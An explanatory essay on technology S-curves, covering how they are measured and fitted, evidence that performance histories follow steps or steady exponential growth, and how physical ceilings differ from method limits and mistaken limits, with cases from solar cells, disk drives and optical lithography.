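# Technology S-Curves: Why Engineering Progress Slows Near Physical Ceilings, and What That Means for a Superhuman Designer

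## The technology S-curve and how it is measured

A technology S-curve is a graph of how well a technology performs against how much work people have put into improving it. For many technologies, the line rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again, in the shape of a stretched S. Researchers often attribute the final slowdown to a physical ceiling, the best performance that a law of nature allows for any design.

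The shape of the curve bears on whether a superhuman designer, a hypothetical AI system that designs engines, chips or lamps better and faster than the best human engineering teams, would slow down near the same ceilings. One view is that it must, because no amount of intelligence changes a law of nature. But human teams may slow down long before the ceiling because they have used up the ideas that come easily to people, in which case a better designer might have a good deal of room left. To tell these cases apart, we first need to know what the graph measures.

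### What goes on the axes

The vertical axis shows a performance metric, a single measured quantity such as lumens of light per watt of electricity or transistors per square millimetre of chip. The choice of metric affects how large an improvement appears. For example, raising a power converter's efficiency from 90 to 99 percent increases efficiency by a tenth but cuts wasted power by a factor of ten, from 10 watts in every hundred to 1. Headroom, the distance between the best current design and the ceiling, is therefore hard to interpret unless we know the metric.

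The horizontal axis shows effort, meaning the research and engineering work that goes into the improvement, measured in researchers, money or design attempts. Research productivity is the rate of improvement divided by the effort spent on it.

The S-curve idea grew out of work in the 1970s and 1980s on technical change as a cumulative process, including Devendra Sahal's *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981). Richard Foster of McKinsey made it popular with managers in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). Foster put effort on the horizontal axis. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) describes how he measured curves for products as different as artificial hearts and tire cords. The explanation for the shape is that developers experiment early on, and most experiments fail. Once they know which approach works, they exploit it, and each unit of effort yields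 more progress. Eventually the technology reaches physical or architectural limits, and research productivity falls.

The production of phthalic anhydride, a chemical used to make paint thickeners and soft plastics, illustrates the last stage of the S-curve, with effort measured in person-years. *Technology Dynamics* (Murray, 2008), a lecture for management students at MIT, describes how scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and elsewhere tried to increase the yield from naphthalene, the raw material. They put in about 100 person-years between 1940 and 1958, and performance improved steadily. Another 70 person-years between 1958 and 1972 brought very little improvement.

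Gans and colleagues caution against treating such a curve as a fact of nature. If its shape depends on when developers stop exploring and start exploiting, then one technology has many possible curves and each firm follows only one of them. Their example is two electric car companies that started with the same lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built its business around swapping existing batteries and ended in liquidation in 2013. Tesla kept developing the batteries, whose cost fell 90 percent between 2010 and 2018. Two companies and a stylised model are limited evidence for their stronger claim that strategy limits long-run performance more than physics does. Their weaker claim, that progress can level off simply because people stopped exploring, is hard to dispute.

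### Effort or time

Most published graphs have years on the horizontal axis because research budgets are harder to find. This doesn't distort the shape of the curve if effort stays constant from year to year. The phthalic anhydride chemists put in five or six person-years per calendar year in both periods, so a graph against time would have looked much the same as one against effort.

When the rate of effort changes, a graph of performance against time has a different shape from a graph of performance against effort. Schilling and Esmundo (2009), in *Technology S-curves in renewable energy alternatives*, point out that a technology can appear to flatten early because its funders lost interest, or appear never to flatten because they kept spending more. Clayton Christensen's 1992 study of disk drives, which Murray uses in the lecture, is an example of the two graphs differing. Across all models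 sold between 1970 and 1989, the density of stored data rose by a steady 34 percent a year, with no sign of an S-curve. Plotted against engineering effort, the same data showed improvement speeding up.

Effort is hard to measure, however. One of Murray's own graphs, on tools that send data up from an oil well during drilling, counts effort in product generations of about three years each, which amounts to measuring time. Schilling and Esmundo used research spending by nine governments because company figures were not available. For fossil fuels, this leaves out most of the research spending. The nine governments spent just under $38 billion between 1974 and 2005, while the ten largest listed oil and gas companies spent over $70 billion.

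### The formula

The usual formula for the S is the logistic curve, which Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe populations. Technology forecasters often call it the Pearl curve, after Raymond Pearl, who rediscovered it in 1920. With P for performance, E for cumulative effort and L for the ceiling, it reads:

P = L / (1 + exp(−k(E − E₀)))

E₀ is the effort at which performance reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how sharply the curve bends. Far below E₀ the exponential term is enormous and P is close to zero. Far above it the term dies away and P creeps toward L without ever arriving. The slope, which is the gain in performance per unit of effort, is:

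dP/dE = kP(1 − P/L)

The two factors have opposing effects on the rate of progress. P grows, as if engineers were building on what they already had, while the bracketed term, the share of the ceiling not yet reached, shrinks toward zero.

If the ceiling L is 100, a unit of effort adds 50k × 0.5, or 25k, at P = 50. It adds 90k × 0.1, or 9k, at P = 90, and about 1k at P = 99. A design at 99 is almost twice as good as one at 50, but improving it by the same amount takes about 25 times as much effort. Climbing from 50 to 90 takes 2.2/k units of effort, from 90 to 99 takes 2.4/k, and from 99 to 99.9 takes 2.3/k. Near the ceiling, each tenfold cut in the remaining gap takes about the same effort but adds a tenth as much performance as the cut before.

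There is no particular engineering reason for the two halves of the curve to mirror each other. Forecasters also use the Gompertz curve, which is steepest at about 37 percent of the ceiling and then takes longer to flatten. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of 25 studies, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) found both curves in use.

### Linear and logarithmic scales

On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale, they represent equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as from 50 to 100. The logistic's slope on a logarithmic scale is its proportional gain per unit of effort, k(1 − P/L), which behaves quite differently from the slope above.

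| Performance P (ceiling 100) | Gain per unit of effort | Proportional gain per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99k | 0.99k |
| 10 | 9k | 0.90k |
| 50 | 25k | 0.50k |
| 90 | 9k | 0.10k |
| 99 | 0.99k | 0.01k |

On a logarithmic scale, the curve loses its S shape. It is steepest at the start, runs almost straight for a while, then bends and flattens. The apparently slow start on the linear graph was a tenfold improvement, from 1 to 10. This explains part of an apparent disagreement in the older literature. *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (Ayres, 1987) describes research productivity as high right after a breakthrough and declining more or less continuously afterward, whereas Foster describes it as starting low. Some of the difference arises because Ayres begins at the breakthrough, but anyone who measures progress in percentages will see a decline from the start regardless.

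Economists measure progress in percentages. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of the metric divided by the number of researchers. If 100 researchers raise a metric by 10 percent in a year, their productivity is 0.1 percent per researcher-year. If the same gain takes 200 researchers, productivity has halved. This measure is the slope of the logarithmic graph when effort is counted in researcher-years.

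Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on Bloom and colleagues' paper, objects to its use of percentages. Under Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, computer chips doubled in density about 25 times after the early 1970s, making them some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, so the commentary finds it unsurprising that it takes many more researchers than the first. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

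A fall in research productivity, measured as percentage improvement per unit of effort, is not a sign of a ceiling. If a technology with no ceiling gained one point from every unit of effort, the second unit would double its performance, the hundredth would add about 1 percent, and the percentage would keep falling. A fall in the absolute gain per unit of effort is better evidence of a ceiling, although running out of ideas would also reduce that gain.

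A graph against time can hide the slowing completely. If proportional research productivity halves every ten years while the number of researchers doubles, the metric grows by the same percentage every year and plots as a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis.

### Estimating the ceiling from the curve

It is tempting to fit the formula to a technology's record and read off L. Schilling and Esmundo came close to this with wind power. They turned its cost upside down, from cents per kilowatt-hour into kilowatt-hours per dollar, so that improvement would go up the page, and set it against cumulative government research spending. The logistic rearranges into a straight line:

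ln(L/P − 1) = kE₀ − kE

Ordinary regression then estimates k and E₀, but someone has to choose L first. The wind study set L at 50 kilowatt-hours per dollar, about two and a half times the best value on record, and the fit was very good, with an adjusted R² of 0.96. The fitted coefficients put the midpoint at around $2.7 billion of cumulative research spending. The study projected that wind would reach the limit by $6 billion, but the formula gives about 45 kilowatt-hours per dollar at that point.

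The best value on record was about 20, below the assumed curve's midpoint of 25, so every observation came from the lower half of the curve. Lowering L kept improving the fit for wind, while raising it kept improving the fit for geothermal power. The L chosen for geothermal was 276, ten times the best value on record, with an R² nearly as high. A good fit therefore did very little to locate the ceiling.

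When P is small, the logistic is almost exactly an exponential, and L and E₀ enter it only in combination, so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives nearly the same early curve. If two technologies have ceilings of 100 and 1,000 and their early curves are aligned, they differ by less than 1 percent when the first is at 1 and by about 8 percent when it is at 9. Ordinary scatter in the data could easily cover the 8 percent difference. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, found that a fit to points from the left side only may fail outright or give wide error bars, and that a few points spread along the whole curve work better than many at one end. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a statistical paper prompted partly by failed pandemic forecasts, reports that fitted curves tend to put the turning point close to the present and leave the final level very uncertain. So for a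 technology that is still accelerating, an estimate of the ceiling has to come from physics or some other argument outside the record.

### Performance curves and adoption curves

Many of the S-curves in business books and newspapers plot how many people use a technology, or its share of the market, rather than its performance. These are called adoption curves or diffusion curves, and the standard source is Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations*. They often have the same formula as performance curves, but their ceiling is the number of possible users. They flatten when few people are left to adopt the technology, regardless of engineering progress. Tsai and colleagues excluded studies of adoption from their review for this reason, though several of the studies they kept forecast patent counts, which measure neither users nor performance.

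The logistic curve arguably suits adoption better than performance. Modis (2007) gives two requirements for this kind of natural growth, a "species" that can multiply and a niche of finite size. Users meet both, since each can win over others and the number of people is limited. For performance, multiplying is only a loose analogy, in that what engineers learn from a better turbine may help them with the next one.

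Studies of wind power have measured both performance and deployment. Schilling and Esmundo measured performance, in kilowatt-hours per dollar. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) instead tracked deployment of wind and solar, country by country. After an erratic start, deployment accelerated briefly, until the technology supplied only about 3 percent of a country's electricity. Growth then continued for a long time at a fairly steady pace of around 0.7 percentage points a year, with spurts and lulls. This pattern fits an ideal S-curve poorly, and the end of acceleration at 3 percent doesn't show how close turbines are to any physical ceiling.

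## Whether performance histories follow an S-curve

Single cases such as phthalic anhydride show that the performance of some technologies levels off. To find out whether most do the same, researchers need many performance histories, chosen without regard to their shape. Two groups have built such collections, and neither found that the S-curve was the usual pattern. One found long flat stretches broken by jumps, and the other found steady percentage growth.

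### Flat stretches and jumps

In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, who study marketing and innovation, published a test of the S-curve on 14 technologies in four markets. They found long periods without improvement, then sharp gains.

They defined a technology as a platform that rests on a unique scientific principle and that firms use to make products for a particular market, and their result depends on this definition. Filament bulbs, fluorescent tubes and LEDs are three technologies because each makes light in a different way. A switch from carbide to tungsten filaments is progress within one technology, and so is the step from floppy disks to hard disks, since both store data magnetically. Fixing the boundary in advance avoids a circular argument, in which an analyst starts a new curve whenever progress picks up and so finds S-curves everywhere.

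Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, extended the work to 36 technologies in seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. They included every platform that firms had sold in those markets, even those that never left a niche, and tracked them for about 50 years on average. They measured each technology by its best product on sale, using the metric that mattered most to mainstream buyers.

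Most of the 36 performance histories did not follow S-curves. Gas-discharge lamps, which pass a current through low-pressure gas, did not improve for almost 20 years. Arc-discharge lamps, which use high-pressure gas, improved every few years and overtook them. Then a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again. During those years without improvement, gas discharge would have appeared to be at the top of its S-curve.

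This verdict on S-curves came from looking at plotted histories, not from the 2010 paper's statistical model, which predicts when one technology overtakes another. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) ran a more formal test in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, using 25 technologies in six markets. They hid the last five years of each history and asked several models to predict them. Their own model, Step And Wait, estimates the size of the next jump and the wait before it. It predicted better than traditional S-shaped curves such as the Gompertz, including versions they built to use the same additional information. However, a model can predict five years well without giving any information about a ceiling further off.

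Some of the flat stretches may also come from how Sood and Tellis recorded performance. The best product on sale stays the same until somebody launches a better one, even if laboratories are making progress. Sood and colleagues note that production constraints, agreements between competitors and regulation can keep a product's performance from improving. Such delays could easily explain a flat stretch of two or three years, but probably not one of twenty. Sood and Tellis also plotted performance against years rather than effort, so a flat stretch may simply be a period of little effort, and Foster's S-curve could still hold in some of these cases.

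### Steady percentage growth

Christopher Magee's group at MIT instead found exponential growth. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied 30 "technological domains", each a set of products that perform one function using one recognisable body of knowledge. Over periods of decades, performance in each domain improved by a roughly constant percentage each year. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, give the range across domains as 3.1 to 65 percent a year. Over 30 years, the slowest of these rates improves a technology 2.5-fold and the fastest more than three-million-fold.

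Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, accept that short segments of these records can look like S-curves, but argue that the pattern does not last. The flattening in disk drive components, for instance, was specific to particular firms. They favour J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond's (2016) description of performance as a random walk around an exponential, in which performance drifts upward at a constant average rate and the effect of an unusually good or bad year persists.

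Singh and colleagues then estimated growth rates for 1,757 domains, which together cover 97 percent of US patents. The rates range from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent for client-server network software. They calculated these rates from the position of each domain's patents in the citation network, using a formula tested on the 30 measured domains. The formula gives each domain a constant rate, so the larger sample adds no evidence about the shape of the curve.

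The two groups' findings differ less than they seem to. A technology that improves by 40 percent every ten years and stands still in between has a history shaped like a staircase. But its average growth is 3.4 percent a year, and on a logarithmic scale a century of it would look much like a straight line with some noise. In general, if the jumps average J on a logarithmic scale and the waits between them average T years, the long-run growth rate is J/T.

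The groups also record performance differently. In Sood and Tellis's histories, a 20-year standstill appears as a long flat line. Magee's group fits its trend only to record-breaking values, so the same standstill appears as a gap between two points.

Sood and colleagues conclude that Moore's law does not generalise across markets, or even across all the technologies in one market. Magee's group could accept that no single doubling time generalises, since each domain has its own rate, but it would still hold that growth is exponential. The group's 30 domains may favour technologies that kept improving, because researchers can only measure a rate where they have many measurements over a long period, as Singh and colleagues point out. A technique that engineers gave up after a few years leaves a short record, and such techniques are probably the most likely to have met a limit early.

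### What a steady rate can hide

Growing effort can keep performance improving at a steady percentage rate even when the absolute gain from each unit of effort is falling. Suppose performance rises with the square root of cumulative effort, so that each doubling of effort improves performance by 41 percent. If cumulative effort grows by 10 percent a year, performance grows by about 4.9 percent a year indefinitely, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. After 30 years, cumulative effort is 17 times as large and performance is 4.2 times as good. The percentage gain from one more unit of effort has fallen to a seventeenth of what it was, and the absolute gain to about a quarter. Chips are the best-known real case of a growing research workforce keeping the rate of improvement steady.

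For a similar reason, Moore's law is difficult to distinguish from Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. When cumulative production grows exponentially, the two laws predict the same history.

Magee and colleagues dispute that effort explains the trend. According to Singh and colleagues, Magee's group found exponential improvement even in domains where patent counts did not grow exponentially, and patent counts correlate well with research spending. If patents are a fair measure of effort, research productivity in those domains fell more slowly than it did for chips, or did not fall at all.

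But a domain's own patents miss work that people do elsewhere. A battery may improve because of chemistry research that isn't in any battery patent. Singh and colleagues say that their exponential also captures gains from science, other technologies and larger-scale production. They also cite a 2020 study by Lafond and others of military products in the Second World War, in which growing production experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to falling costs. So we would need a fuller measure of effort to tell whether research productivity fell.

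### Why fitted plateaus come out too low

The wind and geothermal fits showed that early data are compatible with many ceilings. The errors also tend to go in one direction.

In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) tested how well a logistic curve fitted to early data recovers the plateau. Wagenvoort generated 10,000 artificial histories from a logistic curve with a known plateau, added modest noise, cut them off early and fitted a logistic curve to the remaining data. When the data stopped at 5 percent of the plateau, the median estimate was only 0.4 times the true value, and more than three-quarters of the estimates were too low. Ordinary nonlinear least squares, a common fitting method, gave a better median of 0.7, but its estimates varied far more, with the middle half ranging from 0.2 to 20 times the true plateau. With both methods, the bias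 lasted until the data covered 30 to 40 percent of the curve.

As in the wind data, a shift in the midpoint compensates for a wrong plateau. With t₀ for the midpoint year, k for the yearly growth rate and hats for estimates, the early part of a logistic gives:

t̂₀ ≈ t₀ + ln(L̂/L)/k

In the simulations, k was 0.3 a year. Estimating the plateau at 0.4L therefore moves the midpoint about three years earlier, which matches the median error Wagenvoort found. The forecasts stayed close to the true curve until it reached about 20 percent of its plateau, then fell below it. The estimates of k were about right because early data show how fast a technology is growing.

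Wagenvoort's correction simulates new histories with the estimated growth rate and noise, measures how far the fits fall short, and scales the original estimate up. For histories that had reached 5 percent of the plateau, this brought the median estimate to roughly the true value, though the middle half of the estimates still ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times that value. The correction also requires a particular form of noise, which real data may not have.

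The thesis is about adoption, and Wagenvoort applies the correction to solar panels and electric cars. The bias should also affect performance data, because it comes from fitting the formula to an incomplete curve, whatever the curve measures. Wagenvoort also found it with Gompertz curves and other kinds of noise. So if a performance history is logistic, fitting a logistic to its first tenth will probably underestimate the ceiling.

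A separate chapter of the thesis compiles 120 historical growth trajectories. The best-fitting curve was an S that is steepest a little before halfway, and it explained nearly 95 percent of the variance. This is weaker evidence about performance, because adoption has to level off eventually and Wagenvoort kept only the trajectories that covered a complete S-curve.

Real performance histories may be even harder to fit than the simulated ones. The simulated noise was independent from year to year, so it tended to average out, but a long standstill does not. Gas-discharge lamps went through a 20-year standstill, and a logistic curve fitted during it would probably have put the ceiling close to the performance of the day. The next jump would have passed that ceiling.

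### Exponential growth below a finite ceiling

A long exponential history is no evidence that a technology has no ceiling, because a logistic curve is nearly exponential at first. When a logistic curve reaches 10 percent of its ceiling, it is only 10 percent below its early exponential trend, so a technology can look exponential until it is within a factor of ten of its ceiling.

If we know the ceiling from physics, we can use the growth rate to calculate how long exponential improvement can last. A technology that could still improve by a factor of H and improves by a fraction g each year would reach its ceiling in ln H / ln(1 + g) years. The table assumes H = 100, and its last column also assumes that the technology follows a logistic curve.

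| Yearly improvement | Time to double | Time to use up a hundredfold headroom | Time from 10 to 50 percent of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 percent | 23 years | 151 years | 72 years |
| 20 percent | 3.8 years | 25 years | 12 years |
| 65 percent | 1.4 years | 9 years | 4.4 years |

The slowest of these technologies would visibly slow down for decades, but engineers working on the fastest might have only four or five years of warning, and they could mistake the first year of the slowdown for a temporary dip.

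The choice of metric can turn an S-curve into an exponential. The formula that the wind study fitted as a straight line can also be written as:

P/(L − P) = exp(k(t − t₀))

For a power converter, P is the efficiency and L is 100 percent, so the left side is the number of useful watts per watt wasted. If efficiency goes from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent over equal periods, its graph looks like the top of an S, but useful output per watt wasted goes from 9 to 99 to 999, still growing about tenfold each period. Singh and colleagues report that different metrics within a domain grow at about the same constant rate, but a metric with a fixed maximum cannot keep growing at that rate as it approaches the maximum.

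A metric can also flatten because engineers turn to another one. Makers of the older cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on resolution until LCD monitors made compactness a selling point. Sood and colleagues suggest that competing on a new feature slows an old technology's progress on its original metric.

The shape also depends on how broadly we define the technology. Suppose three techniques succeed one another, each with its own S-curve, with method limits of 10, 100 and 1,000, and each takes the lead 20 years after the one before. Each technique flattens, but the best available performance rises tenfold every 20 years, or about 12 percent a year, and follows a bumpy straight line on a logarithmic scale. Lighting in Sood and Tellis's data behaved a little like this, because arc-discharge lamps kept the best available performance rising while gas discharge did not improve.

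Both groups define a technology more narrowly than "all lighting", tying each one to a scientific principle or a body of knowledge. But one such technology can still include several techniques with different limits, as magnetic storage does with floppy and hard disks. In the example of the three techniques, progress stops at 1,000 unless someone finds a fourth, and the earlier history doesn't show whether one exists.

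## Physical ceilings and mistaken ceilings

A fitted curve is a poor guide to the ceiling, so engineers usually calculate the ceiling from other evidence. The result may be one of three kinds of limit. A physical ceiling comes from a law of nature and holds for every design. A method limit is the best value that one principle or technique can reach, and another technique may pass it. An apparent ceiling is a limit that engineers believed in or estimated, and it may be wrong.

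We can tell whether a number is a physical ceiling, a method limit or an apparent ceiling by listing the assumptions behind it and asking whether a design could break them. If the calculation assumes only laws of nature and the conditions of the problem, such as the temperature of the surrounding air, no design can break its assumptions, and the number is a physical ceiling. The Carnot limit on heat engines is an example. If one of the assumptions describes the technique, the number is a method limit, and engineers can pass it by changing technique. If one of the assumptions is a guess about how good lenses or materials will get, the number is only an apparent ceiling. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, a review of the limits on computer hardware, Markov (2014) similarly advises engineers who find a limit in their way to understand its assumptions.

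### A method limit for solar cells

In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the highest efficiency a solar cell with a single light-absorbing layer could reach. The layer is a semiconductor with a band gap, the minimum energy a photon (a particle of light) needs to free an electron. Photons with less energy pass through the layer. Photons with more energy free an electron, but the excess turns into heat. A smaller gap therefore wastes more energy as heat, while a larger gap lets more photons pass through. The best compromise converts about 33 percent of the energy in sunlight at ground level.

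Guillemoles, Kirchartz and colleagues (2019), in *Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed*, set out the five assumptions behind this figure:

1. The cell absorbs every photon above the band gap and none below it.
2. Each absorbed photon frees exactly one electron.
3. The freed electrons cool to the temperature of the cell.
4. Electrons that the cell fails to collect fall back only by emitting light.
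5. The electrical contacts are perfect.

The limit holds only within these assumptions, and a design that gets round one of them can exceed it.

Tandem cells do this by stacking two absorbers. A layer of perovskite, a crystalline material with a large band gap, sits on top of silicon, which has a smaller one. The perovskite absorbs the high-energy photons and wastes less of their energy as heat than silicon would, while the silicon absorbs many of the photons that pass through. The theoretical limit is up to 43 percent for this pair and 33.7 percent for a single absorber, according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026). LONGi, a Chinese manufacturer, announced its 35.5 percent cell in July 2026. It had already passed the single-absorber limit in November 2023 with a 33.9 percent tandem, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency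 for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026). Its best cell without a perovskite layer has an efficiency of 28.13 percent.

So 33.7 percent is a method limit, and so is 43 percent, because engineers can add a third layer. With unlimited layers, the ceiling for unconcentrated sunlight is about 68 percent.

Even a solar cell with one absorber can sometimes beat the Shockley-Queisser limit for its band gap. The limit assumes that the cell absorbs every photon above the gap, but a perfect absorber is also a perfect emitter, so it loses more electrons by giving off light. *Exceeding the Shockley-Queisser limit within the detailed balance framework* (Bercx, Saniz and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption and calculates that a thin layer that misses some photons can exceed the limit, most often in materials with small band gaps.

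### Three ways to state headroom

Raising a gas power plant's efficiency from 60 to 64 percent cuts its fuel use by 6.25 percent for the same output. The fuel needed per unit of electricity is 1 divided by the efficiency, so it falls from 1.667 to 1.5625 units. A 1,000-megawatt plant running all year would burn 13.7 terawatt-hours of fuel instead of 14.6.

We also need a ceiling to calculate the headroom. The real ceiling depends on the temperatures in the plant, but we'll assume 80 percent for simplicity.

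| Measure of headroom | At 60 percent | At 64 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points below the ceiling | 20 | 16 |
| Remaining multiple (ceiling divided by current value) | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Share of avoidable losses removed since 60 percent | none | 20 percent |

The technology looks nearly finished when measured by the remaining multiple, since no future plant could get more than 25 percent more electricity from the same fuel. But the same four-point gain also removes a fifth of the avoidable losses, which makes it look like a large step. Both measures are correct. As a share of all the energy the plant wastes, including the part that physics requires, the reduction is 10 percent, from 40 to 36 units per 100 units of fuel energy.

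Close to a ceiling, the remaining multiple understates improvements that can matter a great deal. Raising the power converter's efficiency from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts waste tenfold but lowers the multiple only from 1.010 to 1.001. Far below a ceiling, the share of the gap closed understates progress instead. If a chip has 1 percent of the highest possible transistor density, doubling the density closes only about 1 percent of the gap, although the customer gets twice as many transistors. The remaining multiple falls from 100 to 50, which describes that change better.

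The choice of ceiling matters as much as the choice of measure. LONGi's cell has a remaining multiple of 1.2 against the limit for its two materials and 1.9 against the limit for unlimited layers. The larger figure is probably the better guide to how much room a better designer would have, since that designer might well change the technique. However, a cell with very many layers may never be practical.

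### Disk drives and the self-fulfilling plateau

Christensen's disk-drive study also provides the best-known case of firms disagreeing about a technology's limit. A disk drive stores data as tiny magnetised spots on a spinning disk, and a part called the head flies just above the surface to write and read them. Manufacturers originally ground their heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, then replaced these with thin-film heads, which they built up in layers using chipmaking techniques. Christensen measured progress by recording density, in bits per square inch.

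IBM abandoned ferrite heads at a density of 3.5 million bits per square inch. Fujitsu kept working on them and reached 30 million, 8.6 times as much. Density across the industry was growing by 34 percent a year, so the difference equals about seven years of normal progress.

If the physics of ferrite had caused the flattening, IBM and Fujitsu should have stalled at about the same density. Christensen found that the point at which a component's progress flattened varied from firm to firm, and that firms gained no strategic advantage by switching early. IBM may still have had good reasons to switch, since a firm can prefer a new technique without believing that the old one is exhausted. Heads were one of several parts that determined density, so ferrite may not fully explain Fujitsu's figure. But the method limit was at least the 30 million that Fujitsu reached.

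Christensen also described two firms that cut back their work on the established technology because they expected it to reach its limit. Its density stopped improving, as they had predicted. When the replacement was late, the firms went back to the old technology and roughly tripled its density.

When people stop trying to improve a technology, a graph of its performance against time can flatten like the top of an S-curve. A plateau is therefore evidence of a ceiling only if people were still trying to improve the technology.

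Forecasts of this kind are hard to test, because a firm that believes in a limit stops doing the work that could disprove it. These two firms found out by accident. We don't know how many other firms abandoned a component with similar room for improvement, because a firm whose replacement arrives on time has no reason to go back and check.

### Optical lithography

In optical lithography, chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machines that do this, called aligners, are measured by the smallest feature they can print, which fell from 10–15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) in the late 1960s to well under 1 micron in the early 1990s. Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994) reconstructs this history from interviews with more than 100 people in the industry and records of every aligner development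 project between 1962 and 1986. Plotted against research effort, the improvement looked like a textbook S-curve. Yet since 1977 experts had repeatedly and wrongly predicted the end of optical lithography.

Their predictions came from two formulas in optics:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

depth of focus = k₂ × λ / NA²

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles. k₁ depends on the lens, the coating and the rest of the process, and k₂ is constant at 0.5. Depth of focus is how far the wafer can sit above or below the ideal position before the image blurs.

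In the late 1970s, experts took k₁ to be about 1.0 and the numerical aperture to be at most about 0.167. They also doubted that aligners could use wavelengths much shorter than 0.24 microns. Dividing 0.24 by 0.167 gives a limit of 1.44 microns.

A wider lens would have helped, but chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. Dividing the second formula by the first gives the ratio of depth of focus to feature size, k₂/(k₁ × NA), which is 0.5/NA when k₁ is 1. The wavelength cancels out, and the ratio equals 3 when NA is 0.167. As long as chipmakers insisted on a ratio of 3, lenses with an NA above 0.167 were no use at any wavelength.

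Over the next decade, nearly all of these assumptions failed. The 0.167 aperture was typical of machines that focused light with mirrors, whose apertures are difficult to widen. Machines with glass lenses went on sale in 1978, and Nikon and Canon, which entered the business in the early 1980s, made a series of breakthroughs in lens design. Chipmakers also learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the feature size, which allowed apertures as large as 0.50. At a wavelength of 0.24 microns, that lowered the limit to 0.48 microns. Better coatings and process control then reduced k₁ to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in research settings. Together, these changes brought the calculated limit down to about 0.2 microns, a seventh of the original figure.

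The optical formulas were correct, but the experts had used values for the equipment of the late 1970s. The 1.44-micron limit they calculated looked like a physical ceiling, but it reflected that equipment. Henderson argues that people in a mature industry come to take the current performance of lenses, coatings and customers for granted, and then mistake it for an absolute limit.

The belief also affected investment. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which uses much shorter wavelengths. The first X-ray machines were meant to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 they would have needed to reach about 0.1 micron to replace optical ones. Henderson points out that if the X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, analysts could later have explained the end of optical lithography as the natural result of the wavelength of light. The forecast did not fulfil itself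 because enough firms kept improving the optical machines.

The 0.2-micron limit that experts accepted in 1994 did not last either. They expected a replacement for optical lithography within three to four years, but twenty years later Markov reported that chipmakers were still using laser light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (0.193 microns), for the 14-nanometre process node. A standard formula puts the smallest spot that a lens can focus with that light at 69 nanometres. Chipmakers got below this figure by lighting the mask at an angle, altering its shapes to compensate for blurring, and splitting one pattern across several exposures.

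Engineers have since used up part of this headroom. For the most critical layers, k₁ fell from around 1.00 in the early days to below 0.30 by 2026, according to a talk abstract published by EUV Litho, which organises workshops on chip lithography. Diffraction prevents k₁ from going below 0.25 for closely spaced lines printed in a single exposure, which is a true limit of the method. That leaves room to reduce k₁ by a factor of only about 1.2, so further progress has to come from several exposures, wider lenses or shorter wavelengths.

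Experts also make the opposite mistake and overlook important limits. Markov recalls an industry forecast of 10-gigahertz processors at the 45-nanometre node, where actual chips ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz, and a 2004 roadmap's forecast of 50 quantum bits by 2012. Both forecasts relied on solutions that nobody had yet developed. The lithography and disk-drive histories stood out because the expected limits were wrong, so they don't show how often forecasts of limits are right.

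### Laws, theorems and conjectures

Some limits are more certain than any forecast about lenses. The Landauer limit on the energy needed to erase a bit follows from thermodynamics, and Shannon's formula for the capacity of a communication channel is a mathematical theorem. A designer can get around such limits only by changing the conditions they apply to. For example, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, but Markov observes that software developers still answer the question for particular programs whenever they review each other's code.

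A secure limit may also be too far away to matter. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd derived bounds on a computer's speed and memory from the speed of light, the gravitational constant and Planck's constant. Markov notes that Moore's law could continue for 150 years under Lloyd's bounds, whereas the industry's own roadmap gave it 10 to 20. Lloyd cautions that designers may never reach these bounds, however ingenious they become. The distance to such a ceiling is therefore only an upper limit on the room for improvement, and the best buildable design may fall well short of the ceiling.

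Other limits are conjectures, which people believe mainly because nobody has beaten them. They include many of the accepted limits on how fast a computer can solve a problem. The most famous, that P is not equal to NP, would rule out fast exact methods for many problems in scheduling and chip layout, but it remains unproved.

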